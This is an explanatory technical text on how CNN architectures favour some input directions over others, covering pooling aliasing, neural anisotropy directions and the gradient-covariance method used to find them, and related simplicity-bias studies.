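Now suppose that the label wave v has frequency ℓ. Pooling puts it in the same place as noise from S − 1 other frequencies. Theorem 1 of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues gives the best accuracy that any classifier could achieve using the pooled signal:

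accuracy = 1 − Q( (√2·ε / 2σ) · γ(ℓ) ), where γ(ℓ)² = S·|m[ℓ]|² / Σ |m[ℓ + kM]|².

The index k runs from 1 to S − 1. Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t, so accuracy is one half, or chance, when the argument is zero. The function γ(ℓ) is a signal-to-noise ratio. Its numerator measures how much of the label wave survives the averaging, and its denominator measures how much of the noise waves that end up at the same frequency survives. ε and σ affect all frequencies alike, so any difference between frequencies comes from γ(ℓ).

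#### A worked example

Suppose the signal has D = 8 values, and the layer averages each value with its neighbour and then keeps every second average, so S = 2 and M = 4. For this averaging filter, |m[ℓ]|² = cos²(πℓ/8). As in the main experiment, ε = 1 and σ = 3.

If the label wave has frequency 1:

1. The averaging step keeps |m[1]|² = cos²(22.5°) = 0.8536 of the label wave's energy.
2. The colliding frequency is 1 + 4 = 5, which on eight positions is the same real wave as frequency 3. The averaging step keeps |m[5]|² = cos²(112.5°) = 0.1464 of its energy.
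3. So γ(1)² = 2 × 0.8536 / 0.1464 = 11.66, and γ(1) = 3.414.
4. The factor √2·ε/2σ is 1.4142/6 = 0.2357, and 0.2357 × 3.414 = 0.805.
5. The best accuracy is 1 − Q(0.805) = 0.790, or 79.0 per cent.

If the label wave has frequency 3, the two energies swap. Then γ(3)² = 2 × 0.1464 / 0.8536 = 0.343 and γ(3) = 0.586, so the argument is 0.2357 × 0.586 = 0.138 and the best accuracy is 55.5 per cent. The same calculation works for the remaining frequencies.

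| Frequency of the label wave | Label energy kept | Colliding noise energy kept | Best accuracy after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.854 | 0.146 | 79.0% |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 63.1% |
| 3 | 0.146 | 0.854 | 55.5% |
| 4 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 50% |

Before pooling, a perfect classifier exists for every row. After pooling, one exists only for frequency 0, where averaging removes all the noise that would otherwise mix with the label signal. At frequency 4, the signal alternates between adjacent positions, so averaging cancels it and leaves nothing to learn. Stronger smoothing, one proposed remedy for aliasing, would protect low-frequency label signals from high-frequency noise, but it would also erase more of the high-frequency label signals.

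The constant in the theorem needs a correction when S is larger than 2, because the proof applies the factor 1/√S to the noise but omits it from the signal. For real-valued signals, the argument of Q should generally be (ε/σ)·|m[ℓ]| / √(Σ |m[ℓ + kM]|²). This agrees with the published formula when S = 2, as in the example, but is smaller by a factor of √(S/2) for stronger pooling. The correction does not change the order of the frequencies.

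A larger gap between the theorem and real networks is that CNNs rarely pool their raw input. They apply convolutional layers first, which could filter out the noise frequencies before pooling mixes them with the label signal. The theorem also covers only linear pooling, such as averaging. Many networks use max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each window. Max-pooling isn't linear and doesn't treat each frequency separately, so the formula is only a rough guide to its effects.

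### Why some directions take longer to learn

If the layers before pooling can filter out the noise, training still has to find the right filter. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show that this can be much harder for some frequencies than for others, even when no information is lost. They use a simplified network that works directly on the strengths of the waves:

f(x) = θᵀA(m ⊙ φ ⊙ x).

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The list φ contains one adjustable factor for each frequency and stands in for a long stack of convolutional layers. The fixed list m contains the averaging factors described earlier, and the matrix A adds together the frequencies that collide. The adjustable weights of the last layer are in θ.

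In this model, the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, including the label's. Perfect accuracy is therefore impossible, but the best achievable accuracy is the same for every ℓ, provided m[ℓ] is not zero. The network can reach it by setting φ[ℓ] to 1/m[ℓ] and all its other factors to zero, so that noise from other directions doesn't mix with the label's signal.

The speed at which gradient descent finds this solution depends on the curvature of the loss, the rate at which its slope changes as a weight moves. With curvature c and step size η, each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηc. If ηc exceeds 2, the error grows. The weight with the greatest curvature therefore limits the step size for every weight, so those with low curvature move slowly.

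Lemma 1 gives the average curvature with respect to φ when the loss is squared error and the weights are random, as they are before training. For each frequency t, it is the sum of two terms:

- a noise term, 2σ²·σ_θ²·m[t]², which every frequency has;
- a signal term, 2ε²·σ_θ²·m[ℓ]², which only the label frequency ℓ has.

Here σ_θ is the standard deviation of the initial weights in θ. (Because of the 1/√S in A, both terms should also carry a factor of 1/S, but this makes no difference to their ratio.) The researchers compare the signal's curvature with the largest curvature due to noise:

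ζ(ℓ) = ε²·m[ℓ]² / (σ²·max m²).

When ζ(ℓ) is much greater than 1, a small step size moves the network quickly towards the solution without large oscillations from the noise. When ζ(ℓ) is around 1 or less, the strongly curved noise directions dominate and training is slow.

The averaging layer from the worked example has max m² = 1, at frequency 0. The experiment on training time uses a noise level of σ = 0.5, which gives ε²/σ² = 4. Then ζ(1) = 4 × 0.854 = 3.4 and ζ(3) = 4 × 0.146 = 0.59, so frequency 1 is in the faster regime and frequency 3 is in the slower one. With σ = 3, ζ(1) = 0.095 and ζ(3) = 0.016. Both frequencies are now in the slower regime, but frequency 1 still has 5.8 times the curvature of frequency 3.

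Training also favoured the larger feature in the earlier example with x₂ = 3y, where the difference in scale came from the data. Here all the waves have the same scale in the input, but the architecture shrinks some of them before they reach the last layer.

Neither calculation fully explains why test accuracy collapses. The simplified network can learn slowly, but it is linear and has too few weights to memorise thousands of noisy examples. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that a CNN prioritises solutions along favoured frequencies. If the label depends on a direction v outside those frequencies, the network fits the training images using noise in the favoured frequencies, and once the training loss is near zero, the gradients are too small to move it much towards v. This account fits the training times and the benefit of extra data, but the lemma does not prove it, because the lemma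 describes average curvature at the start of training, which may change as the weights move.

### What several channels can recover

Theorem 1 applies to one signal passing through one pooling layer, whereas a convolutional layer produces many channels, each with its own filter. Together, several channels can preserve information that each one loses. For example, one channel can map two neighbouring values, a and b, to (a + b)/√2, while another maps them to (a − b)/√2. Each channel replaces two values with one, so each suffers from aliasing. But the sum of the two outputs is √2·a and their difference is √2·b, so a later layer can recover both values exactly.

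Haider and colleagues give a general condition for this in linear layers that act on one-dimensional signals. A strided layer is invertible if the squared length of its output is always at least some fixed positive multiple of the squared length of its input. Aliasing contributes terms that are summed over all the layer's filters, and terms from different filters can cancel. In the example with a and b, they cancel completely, and the layer preserves length exactly. So a strided layer with enough suitable filters can keep all the information in its input.

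Ribeiro and Schön tested whether trained CNNs benefit from such redundancy. They generated 32 × 32 images of waves with 400 different frequencies and random phases, and trained networks on 20,000 of them to identify the frequency. ResNets that shrink the image twice did better than fully connected networks, which do not shrink it. When the researchers added noise, more channels improved accuracy, but more depth did not and sometimes reduced it.

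A 20-layer ResNet identified 99.2 per cent of the waves correctly, although more than half of the frequency components in its intermediate signals were aliased. It had not learned to prevent aliasing, so it must have worked around it. Ribeiro and Schön suspect that the redundant channels made this possible, but their experiment does not establish the mechanism. In a 34-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, about half the components were aliased, and the proportion was almost the same for correctly and incorrectly classified images.

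These results make it less likely that lost information alone explains the failures on D(v), at least in networks with many channels. Uneven training speed is a more plausible explanation, because it can favour some frequencies even when the network preserves all of them. Removing the pooling layers would reduce both effects, so this experiment does not distinguish between them.

The two tasks also differ greatly in difficulty. In the test with 99.2 per cent accuracy, the noise at each pixel ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.29, while the whole wave typically had a length of about 16. This made the signal about 55 times as strong as the noise in any one direction. In the main D(v) experiment, the signal was a third as strong as the noise.

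## What are neural anisotropy directions, and how are they found?

The D(v) experiments used waves for convenience, but an architecture's preferences need not follow the Fourier basis. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues therefore define a basis from those preferences. An architecture's neural anisotropy directions (NADs) are mutually perpendicular directions of unit length in input space, ranked by how easily the network separates data along them. "Anisotropy" means having different properties in different directions. There are as many NADs as input values, so an architecture for 32 × 32 greyscale images has 1,024 of them, and each can be displayed as an image. A direction's rank is its NAD index, and a low index means the architecture prefers that direction.

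This definition doesn't include a way to measure preference. One way is to train networks on D(v) and record their test accuracy, but there are infinitely many directions, and each needs its own training run. Testing random directions doesn't help much, because accuracy was about the same for most of them. We would almost need to know the NADs already to choose which directions to test.

### Two points instead of a dataset

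To avoid training altogether, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues replaced the dataset with two points: an input x with the label +1, and the input x + v with the label −1. They call this pair a discriminative dipole. A network f with a single output separates the pair well if f(x) and f(x + v) are far apart, so a natural score is

q(v) = (f(x) − f(x + v))².

Any other increasing function of the gap would also do. The next step is a first-order approximation, f(x + v) ≈ f(x) + vᵀ∇f(x), where ∇f(x) is the input gradient and vᵀ∇f(x) is the slope of the output along v. This is exact for a linear network and gets worse the more the function bends between the two points. The score becomes

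q(v) ≈ (vᵀ∇f(x))².

Averaging over random initialisations gives

E[(vᵀ∇f(x))²] = vᵀ E[∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ] v = vᵀGv.

In the gradient covariance matrix G, the entry in row i and column j is the average product of the slopes for pixels i and j. For a unit vector v, vᵀGv is the mean squared slope along v in untrained networks. The first NAD is the unit vector that maximizes vᵀGv, which is the eigenvector of G with the largest eigenvalue. Each later NAD maximizes vᵀGv among the unit vectors perpendicular to all earlier NADs. Each eigenvalue is the mean squared slope along its eigenvector.

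Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024) point out in *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* that averaging gradients from different initialisations can hide how steep the individual networks are, because the gradients can cancel. With the usual random weights, the mean gradient is zero for every architecture, since reversing the signs of the last layer's weights reverses the gradient, and both versions of the network are equally likely. Squaring the slopes before averaging them prevents this cancellation.

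### Two upper bounds

So far, G describes only untrained networks. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues use two inequalities to connect it to learning.

Their Lemma 2 concerns speed. How much one small training step can raise q(v) depends on how steeply q(v) changes with the weights. According to the lemma, this steepness is, on average, at most a constant times the product of two quantities:

- the typical slope of the network along v, which is √(vᵀGv);
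- the typical amount by which a small change in the weights alters that slope.

If untrained networks are nearly flat along v, the first steps of training on the dipole will therefore usually be small.

A different matrix, made of mixed second derivatives, measures how much weight changes alter the slope, and it could rank the directions differently from G. In the simplified pooling network of the previous section, the two rankings agree because both matrices are diagonal, with entries proportional to m², the squared averaging factors. With the averaging filter from the eight-value example, both rank the directions from low frequency to high.

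Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also estimated both sets of directions for LeNet, VGG-11 and ResNet-18. The leading directions looked very similar, but the estimates from the mixed derivatives were much noisier. Those derivatives are tiny in most untrained networks, and the matrix that holds them can have more than a trillion entries. The researchers therefore used G alone in all their experiments.

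The other inequality concerns the share of random networks that already separate the dipole before any training. It follows from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity that is never negative can greatly exceed its mean:

P(q(v) ≥ η) ≤ vᵀGv / η, approximately.

If vᵀGv is 0.001, for example, at most 1 per cent of initialisations can reach a score of 0.1, because a larger share would by itself push the mean above 0.001. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues interpret this to mean that when vᵀGv is small, few settings of the weights separate data along v, so training should have trouble finding one.

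Both inequalities are upper bounds, so they motivate the method but do not prove it. A small bound shows that a direction starts out unfavourable, but a large bound does not show that it starts out favourable. For example, two directions can both have vᵀGv = 1. Along one, every random network has a squared slope of 1. Along the other, one network in a hundred has a squared slope of 100 and the rest are flat. For η = 1, the bound is 100 per cent in both cases, but the true shares are 100 per cent and 1 per cent.

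The inequalities also apply only to random weights and a dipole without noise, whereas a network trained on D(v) has to find v among a thousand noisy directions. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether trained networks prefer the eigenvectors of G. Later theoretical work gives some support for this preference. Movahedi and colleagues argue that early in training, the slopes change mainly along directions where G is already large. They also cite a 2021 follow-up that links NADs, for a linear task, to the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one input changes the output on another.

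### The algorithm

The procedure has five steps:

1. Give the network a single output and choose an input x.
2. Draw many random initialisations of the weights.
3. For each initialisation, compute the input gradient at x.
4. Multiply each gradient by its own transpose and average the resulting matrices to get G.
5. Compute the eigenvectors of G and sort them by eigenvalue in descending order.

The published script, *nad_computation.py*, draws 10,000 networks and uses one image of random Gaussian noise as x. It does the last two steps with principal component analysis, which also subtracts the mean gradient. The mean is zero, so the subtraction changes nothing apart from sampling error. *lenet_nad.py* uses the same settings to compute LeNet's directions. The repository of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also has precomputed directions for logistic regression, VGG-11, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121.

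The script estimates each gradient by raising and lowering one pixel at a time, which takes 2 × 1,024 evaluations per network. Testing 10,000 networks takes about 20 million evaluations and no training. Training a separate network on each of 1,024 waves, with 20 passes through 10,000 images, takes about 205 million evaluations plus the weight updates, and it tests only one basis.

However, the amount of computation grows quickly with image size. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' work, objected that the method would need a great deal of computation for larger inputs. A greyscale image of 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as one of 32 × 32, so each gradient needs 49 times as many evaluations, and G has about 2.5 billion entries.

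One detail of the implementation departs from the derivation. The slope for pixel i is

(f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h,

where eᵢ is the image in which pixel i is 1 and all others are 0. This approaches the true derivative as h shrinks, but Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues set h = 100. They found that exact gradients, which software can compute directly, did not give meaningful results. They suspect that a large step hides small local fluctuations in the function, but they left the question for future research.

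The step is very large compared with the input. The noise image's pixels have a standard deviation of 1, and the image has a vector length of about 32, so changing one pixel by 100 produces an image that consists mostly of that pixel. The algorithm therefore measures how random networks respond to a single extremely bright or dark pixel, whereas the two-point argument concerns the slope at x. If the resulting directions predict what trained networks do, that supports the algorithm more directly than the argument behind it.

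G can also depend on the input x at which the gradient is measured, except in a linear network, where the gradient is the same everywhere. Movahedi and colleagues therefore average over random Gaussian inputs as well as over initialisations.

### A two-pixel example

Consider a network that averages two pixels and multiplies the result by one random weight θ with mean zero:

f(x) = θ·(x₁ + x₂)/2.

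1. The input gradient is (θ/2, θ/2) for every input.
2. The gradient times its own transpose is a 2 × 2 matrix with θ²/4 in every entry.
3. Averaging over initialisations gives G, which has var(θ)/4 in every entry.
4. Multiplying G by (1, 1) gives var(θ)/2 times (1, 1), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue var(θ)/2.
5. Multiplying G by (1, −1) gives (0, 0), so (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.

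Scaled to unit length, the NADs are (1, 1)/√2, which represents the sum of the pixels, and (1, −1)/√2, which represents their difference. This network's output doesn't depend on the difference, so the images (3, 1) and (1, 3) both produce 2θ, whatever the weight. On D(v), the network can reach perfect accuracy if v is the sum direction, but it can't do better than chance if v is the difference direction.

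In real networks, an unfavourable direction may be only faintly visible. To imitate this, we can add a weak connection to the difference, with a separate weight of the same variance:

f(x) = θ₁·(x₁ + x₂)/2 + θ₂·(x₁ − x₂)/20.

The directions stay the same, but the eigenvalues are now var(θ)/2 and var(θ)/200, a ratio of 100. If the label determines only the sum, so that x = y·(1, 1)/√2, the output is 0.707·θ₁·y, and training has to bring θ₁ to 1.41 for the output to equal y. If the label determines only the difference, the output is 0.0707·θ₂·y, and θ₂ has to reach 14.1.

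With squared error and step size η, each training step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − η in the first task and by 1 − 0.01η in the second. For the same small step size, learning the difference therefore takes about 100 times as many steps, which matches the ratio of the eigenvalues. So G predicts training speed in this linear network without noise.

### Architectures without preferred directions

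For some architectures, G gives no meaningful ranking of directions. In logistic regression, where f(x) = θᵀx, the gradient is the weight vector θ. If the weights are independent with variance σ², then G is σ² times the identity matrix. All its eigenvalues are equal, so any set of perpendicular directions can serve as its eigenvectors.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues prove the same for a fully connected network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Movahedi and colleagues extend the result to deeper networks of this kind and to CNNs without pooling or skip connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer. This agrees with the finding that removing the pooling layers made accuracy on D(v) nearly equal across frequencies.

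Estimated eigenvalues will still differ somewhat because the number of sampled networks is finite. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues observed a mild decline for a fully connected network with three hidden layers and attributed it to sampling. If all 1,024 true eigenvalues equal 1, estimates from 10,000 independent gradients should range from about (1 − 0.32)² = 0.46 to (1 + 0.32)² = 1.74, where 0.32 is √(1,024/10,000). A nearly fourfold drop from the first index to the last would therefore not be evidence of a preference.

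### The directions in real networks

For standard CNNs, G is far from the identity. The first few NADs differ so much between architectures that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues call them an architecture's signature. Their energy lies at frequencies where the same network did well in the earlier experiments with single waves. A NAD can also mix many frequencies. Those of ResNet-18 do, and their Fourier spectra have separate spikes, like a comb. Aliasing, which merges equally spaced frequencies, may contribute to these spikes, but Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did not analyse how each layer shapes the directions.

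According to the thesis *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), the preferred directions typically align with low frequencies. But in DenseNet-121, for example, the NADs are not ordered from low frequency to high.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested whether the ranking predicts what happens in training by repeating the main D(v) experiment with v taken from each network's own NADs. Test accuracy fell steadily as the NAD index rose, whereas it had not fallen steadily with frequency when v was a Fourier wave. This is the best evidence for the method, because the ranking came entirely from untrained networks but predicted the accuracy of trained ones.

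Accuracy was related to the size of the eigenvalues as well as their order. In networks whose eigenvalues fell quickly, accuracy dropped at lower indices and more sharply. ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 had the strongest bias of this kind, although they perform best on photographs. The fully connected network with three hidden layers generalised perfectly for every direction, as expected from its nearly equal eigenvalues.

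The ranking also predicted training speed. LeNet and ResNet-18 took much longer to reach a small training loss when v had a high index, even at noise levels where they eventually reached almost 100 per cent test accuracy for every direction.

### A planted signal in CIFAR-10

No single linear feature determines the class of a photograph. To test whether NADs also matter for photographs, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues introduced such a feature into the CIFAR-10 training images. With two classes, this means replacing each image's component along a chosen NAD with +0.05 for one class and −0.05 for the other. Spread over 1,024 pixels, this signal is about 0.0016 per pixel.

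One direction can encode only two of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, so the signal needs five directions. The researchers used two neighbouring NADs, with indices i and i + 1, in each of the three colour channels, which gives six directions. They then trained a ResNet-18 on the altered images and tested it on the original test images, which have no planted signal. Test accuracy will therefore be high if the network has learned from the ordinary image content and low if it has learned to rely on the signal.

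Test accuracy was very low when the signal was in the first NADs. It rose gradually as the researchers moved the signal to higher indices, and the network generalised almost perfectly when the signal was in the last NADs.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that the network fits the training data using the lowest-index NADs that suffice. It would then learn the ordinary features in directions before the signal, but not those in directions after it. The gradual rise in accuracy is important to this account because one might expect a sudden jump at some index if the network either learned the signal or missed it.

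The NeurIPS reviewer accepted that the network could pick up the signal in some directions but not others. However, the reviewer objected that this reveals nothing about where the real features of CIFAR-10 lie, because the same pattern would probably appear with synthetic data. This is a fair limit on what the experiment shows, but it doesn't rule out the narrower claim that ResNet-18 picks up a planted signal more easily at low indices.

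The narrower claim also has a problem, because the signal is the same size in every direction, while photographs naturally vary more in some directions than in others. They vary most at low frequencies, where the first NADs tend to lie. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, two photographs whose average brightness differs by 0.1 are 0.1 × 32 = 3.2 apart along the direction of uniform brightness, or 64 times the size of the signal. A network that relies on such a direction will get badly misleading values from ordinary test images.

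Along a direction where photographs hardly vary, the misleading values would be small, and other features might still produce the right answer. Test accuracy could therefore rise with the NAD index even if the network relied on the signal equally at every index. The D(v) experiments do not have this problem, because their noise is equally strong in every direction perpendicular to v. Planting the signal along the same directions for a fully connected network, which has no directional bias, could separate the two explanations. If its test accuracy rose in the same way, the cause would be the photographs rather than the architecture.

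### Reversing the order of the directions

For the other CIFAR-10 test, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues left the labels alone and rearranged the images. They wrote each image as a sum of NADs, reversed the list of components, and rebuilt the image:

x′ = U·flip(Uᵀx),

where the columns of U are the NADs. With only three directions, an image with the components (5, 2, 1) would become one with the components (1, 2, 5). Whatever the image contained along the most preferred direction now lies along the least preferred one. The transformation preserves all distances between images and can be undone exactly, so no information is lost.

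The researchers trained several CNNs on the original images and on the reversed ones, with the same settings. Training error was close to zero in both cases, but test accuracy was significantly lower on the reversed images. They conclude that these architectures generalise well on photographs because their preferred directions match the useful features, and that without this match the networks fit noise. In the first two-pixel network, reversal swaps the sum and the difference, so a task that depends on the sum would become impossible.

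The experiment shows that these CNNs depend on how information is arranged in the input, but it is weaker evidence that the NAD ranking is the part of the arrangement that matters. A convolutional layer applies the same filters across the whole image to detect small local patterns, which suits photographs because nearby pixels are usually related. The NADs of these networks are not simply waves in order of frequency, so reversing them probably also mixes distant pixels and destroys many local patterns. Other transformations that scramble the pixels might reduce accuracy too, even without reversing the ranking.

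A random rotation of the input space would be a useful comparison. Like reversal, it destroys local patterns, but it spreads the information roughly evenly over all the NADs instead of moving the most important part to the end. If the ranking is what matters, reversal should reduce accuracy more than a random rotation does.

The reviewer proposed a more direct test on a network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, which was to find a test image with small components along two of the top NADs, remove or swap those components, and see whether the prediction changes. Few photographs would qualify if the top NADs are low-frequency patterns, since most of a photograph's energy is at low frequencies. After reading the researchers' reply, the reviewer raised the paper's rating to a weak accept but remained unconvinced that NADs are related to how well current networks perform on real tasks. Other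 reviewers were more positive, though two also asked for results on a dataset other than CIFAR-10.

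## Which feature does a network use when several would do?

To study feature choice directly, one can train a network on two features that each determine the label, then remove one and see whether accuracy falls. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2021), largely the same group that introduced NADs, did this in a short workshop paper, *A Neural Anisotropic View of Underspecification in Deep Learning*. Their convolutional networks chose between features according to NAD index, and sometimes used a much more complicated feature instead of a perfect linear one, but their fully connected network did not.

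### Two linear signals side by side

The first experiment uses 32 × 32 images with two channels. The first channel comes from D(v₁) and the second from D(v₂), and both have the same label. The directions v₁ and v₂ are NADs of the network under test. The signal size ε is 1 in the first channel and 0.5 in the second, and the noise level σ is 1 in both. The training and test sets each contain 10,000 images.

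Either channel alone is enough to classify every image correctly, so infinitely many flat boundaries separate the classes, each combining v₁ and v₂ in different proportions. To find out which combination a network had learned, the researchers measured its test accuracy with both channels present, then with the second channel set to zero, and then with the first set to zero. A network that relies only on the first channel will stay accurate when the second is set to zero and fall to chance when the first is.

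They repeated this for many pairs of NAD indices and averaged the results over three seeds. For many pairs, ResNet-18 used only the channel whose direction had the lower index, sometimes even when the other channel had the larger signal. When both directions were near the top of the ranking, the network combined the two channels. When both were near the bottom, its accuracy was poor even with both channels present, as it had been on D(v) alone. LeNet behaved similarly.

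The multilayer perceptron (MLP), with hidden layers of 100 and 20 units, classified the complete images perfectly for every pair. Its accuracy fell when either channel was missing, but it fell less when the first channel, which has the larger signal, remained. The indices made no visible difference, as expected for a network whose gradient covariance G gives no ranking of directions.

The fall in the MLP's accuracy shows that the network had also learned some of the noise. A boundary that depends only on v₁ and v₂ would stay perfectly accurate with either channel, because the noise has no component along those directions. A network that also responds to noise is more likely to make mistakes when it loses part of the signal.

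A blank channel is also unlike anything in the training data, so a network might fail on it for reasons unrelated to feature choice. However, the researchers also plotted slices of the decision boundary in the plane of the two signals, and these agreed with the accuracy tests. As the indices changed, the boundary in the CNNs rotated from depending on one signal to depending on the other, while its tilt in the MLP stayed about the same. The tilt also affects how far each input is from the boundary, and therefore how small a perturbation can change the prediction.

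#### How size and direction trade off

A simple linear model shows how a favoured direction can outweigh a larger signal. Suppose the architecture multiplies the signal in each channel by a fixed factor, s₁ or s₂, before the last layer applies its weights, θ₁ and θ₂. If x₁ and x₂ are the signals, the output is θ₁·s₁·x₁ + θ₂·s₂·x₂. With squared error and both weights starting at zero, gradient descent ends with the first channel supplying this share of the output:

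s₁²ε₁² / (s₁²ε₁² + s₂²ε₂²).

In this model, s² is proportional to the direction's eigenvalue in G. With ε₁ = 1 and ε₂ = 0.5, the result depends on the ratio of the eigenvalues:

| Second eigenvalue divided by first | Share from first channel | Share from second channel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 4% | 96% |

The first row resembles the MLP, which used both channels but relied more on the larger signal. The last row resembles a CNN that barely uses the larger signal because that signal lies in an unfavoured direction. The model has no noise or non-linear layers, so it can't predict the exact index at which a real network will switch.

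### A linear signal beside a photograph

In the second experiment, the two features also differ in difficulty. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues turned CIFAR-10 into a two-class task by giving one label to its first five classes and the other to the last five. The classes are in alphabetical order, so this split ignores visual similarity. For example, cats and dogs have different labels, as do automobiles and trucks. The researchers then added a fourth channel to each photograph's three colour channels, using a sample from D(v) with the same label as the photograph. They used 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

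A flat boundary in the fourth channel would classify every image correctly. A network that relies on the photograph needs a much more complicated boundary and will still misclassify some new images.

The MLP always used the linear channel. LeNet and ResNet-18 used it only when v was one of the first few NADs. For later NADs, they used the photograph and ignored the linear channel, even though this lowered their test accuracy. They seemed unable to combine the two sources, and the switch between them was sudden. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues believed they were the first to report standard vision networks consistently choosing a non-linear solution when a perfect linear one was available.

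The researchers chose the noise level to make the switch clear, using σ = 3 for the MLP and ResNet-18 but σ = 1 for LeNet. This matters little for their main purpose, because one counterexample is enough to show that networks do not always prefer a linear boundary. But the index at which the switch happens depends on the noise level, so it is weak evidence about ordinary images. The switching points of the two CNNs are also not comparable, because their noise levels differed. With less noise, CNNs can learn D(v) even in unfavoured directions, and the switch would probably happen at a higher index or not at all.

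It is also unclear whether the CNNs could have learned the linear signal. On D(v) alone, with σ = 3 and 10,000 examples, ResNet-18 generalised badly at high indices. When the photographs were also present, it may have used them because it couldn't learn the signal in the fourth channel, rather than because it favoured one of two learnable features. Both would be effects of inductive bias, but only the second would show which feature the network uses when it can learn either. Training the same networks on the fourth channel alone, with all 50,000 examples, would help separate these explanations.

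### Earlier evidence for a simplicity bias

Many researchers had expected networks to choose the linear channel because of the simplicity bias, the conjectured tendency of trained networks to prefer simple functions. Three influential studies had supported this conjecture using different measures of simplicity.

#### Slowly varying functions

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, measured simplicity by frequency, meaning how rapidly a function's output rises and falls as its input changes. They trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves from 200 points. The network learned the low-frequency waves first, a tendency called spectral bias, even when the highest-frequency wave was ten times as strong as the lowest.

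Randomly changing a trained network's weights damaged the high-frequency parts of its function more than the low-frequency parts. Rahaman and colleagues concluded that only a small region of weight space can produce high frequencies. They also added waves to the labels of the MNIST handwritten digits. Low-frequency waves harmed performance on validation data, but high-frequency waves hardly changed the best validation score reached during training, because the network learned the true labels before it fit the waves.

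The frequency of a function is different from the frequency of an image. On D(v), a network can succeed with the function vᵀx, which rises just as steadily along v whether v is a pattern of fine stripes or broad ones. Spectral bias concerns the frequency of the function, so it gives no reason to expect the large differences between directions that CNNs show. The two kinds of frequency can still interact. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) found that classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet have a spectral bias, and that it is sensitive to the low image frequencies that dominate natural photographs.

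Theory suggests a way to connect the two. In *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved that training can be split into separate components along the eigenfunctions of the neural tangent kernel. The network learns each component at a rate set by its eigenvalue. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, very large networks learn simpler components more easily. But the kernel depends on the architecture, so a CNN could learn vᵀx quickly for one direction v and slowly for another, even though both functions look equally simple.

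#### Linear classifiers early in training

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, studied the order in which networks learn. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, updates the weights using small batches of examples. Their tasks included the same division of CIFAR-10 into its first five and last five classes.

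They asked how much of a network's success a linear classifier could explain. Let F be the network's prediction, L the linear classifier's prediction and Y the true label. The mutual information I(F; Y) measures how much F reveals about Y, and I(F; Y | L) measures how much F adds for someone who already knows L. The difference,

μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L),

is the part of the network's success that the linear classifier accounts for. If the network's prediction adds nothing to L, the second term is zero and the linear classifier explains everything.

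On the divided CIFAR-10, the linear classifier accounted for 80 per cent of the CNN's success when the CNN first matched the best linear performance. A random classifier equally informative about the labels would have accounted for only 31 per cent. Later in training, the network learned more complicated rules but kept what it shared with the linear classifier, even after it had fit every training example.

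Nakkiran and colleagues claim only that some linear classifier often agrees closely with the network's predictions during the early phase, and they stress that the network's decision boundary need not be linear. This claim is compatible with a CNN that ignores a linear fourth channel, because the CNN could still begin with a roughly linear classifier of the photographs. They also note that several linear classifiers perform equally well on this task, so the one a network learns first may depend on its initialisation. The experiments with NADs suggest it can depend on the architecture too.

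#### Boundaries with few pieces

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues made the strongest claim in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). They measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest linear pieces a classifier needs to reach the best possible accuracy using only that feature. A linear feature needs one piece because all the positive examples lie on one side and all the negative ones on the other. A five-slab feature needs four because the classes alternate across five separate intervals.

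Their main synthetic dataset had one linear feature and 49 five-slab features, each of which determined the label on its own. To find out which ones a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its connection with the label but preserves its distribution. Shuffling the linear feature reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all 49 five-slab features had no effect on the predictions. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks.

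When the researchers removed the linear feature from the training data, networks learned the complex ones and reached 100 per cent accuracy. So these networks could learn the complex features but did not when the linear one was available. The CIFAR-10 experiment with the extra channel has no such comparison.

Shah and colleagues also showed that the bias can reduce ordinary test accuracy. They made the linear feature noisy, so it could predict only 95 per cent of labels, and combined it with seven-slab features that could predict all of them. Fully connected networks still relied on the linear feature and scored about 95 per cent. Shah and colleagues tried different learning rates, batch sizes and other training settings, which did not help, but they caution that changing the training method in some other way might.

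In one image test, each automobile appeared below a handwritten 0 and each truck below a handwritten 1. Four modern CNNs, including ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, used only the digit. Shuffling the vehicles had no effect, although a network trained only on the vehicles could tell them apart with 95.4 per cent accuracy.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the NAD experiments. Shah and colleagues randomly rotated their synthetic data, so neither the linear feature nor the complex ones had a systematic advantage because of their direction. This let them compare boundaries of different shapes, but their results don't show what happens when an architecture strongly favours the direction of a complex feature.

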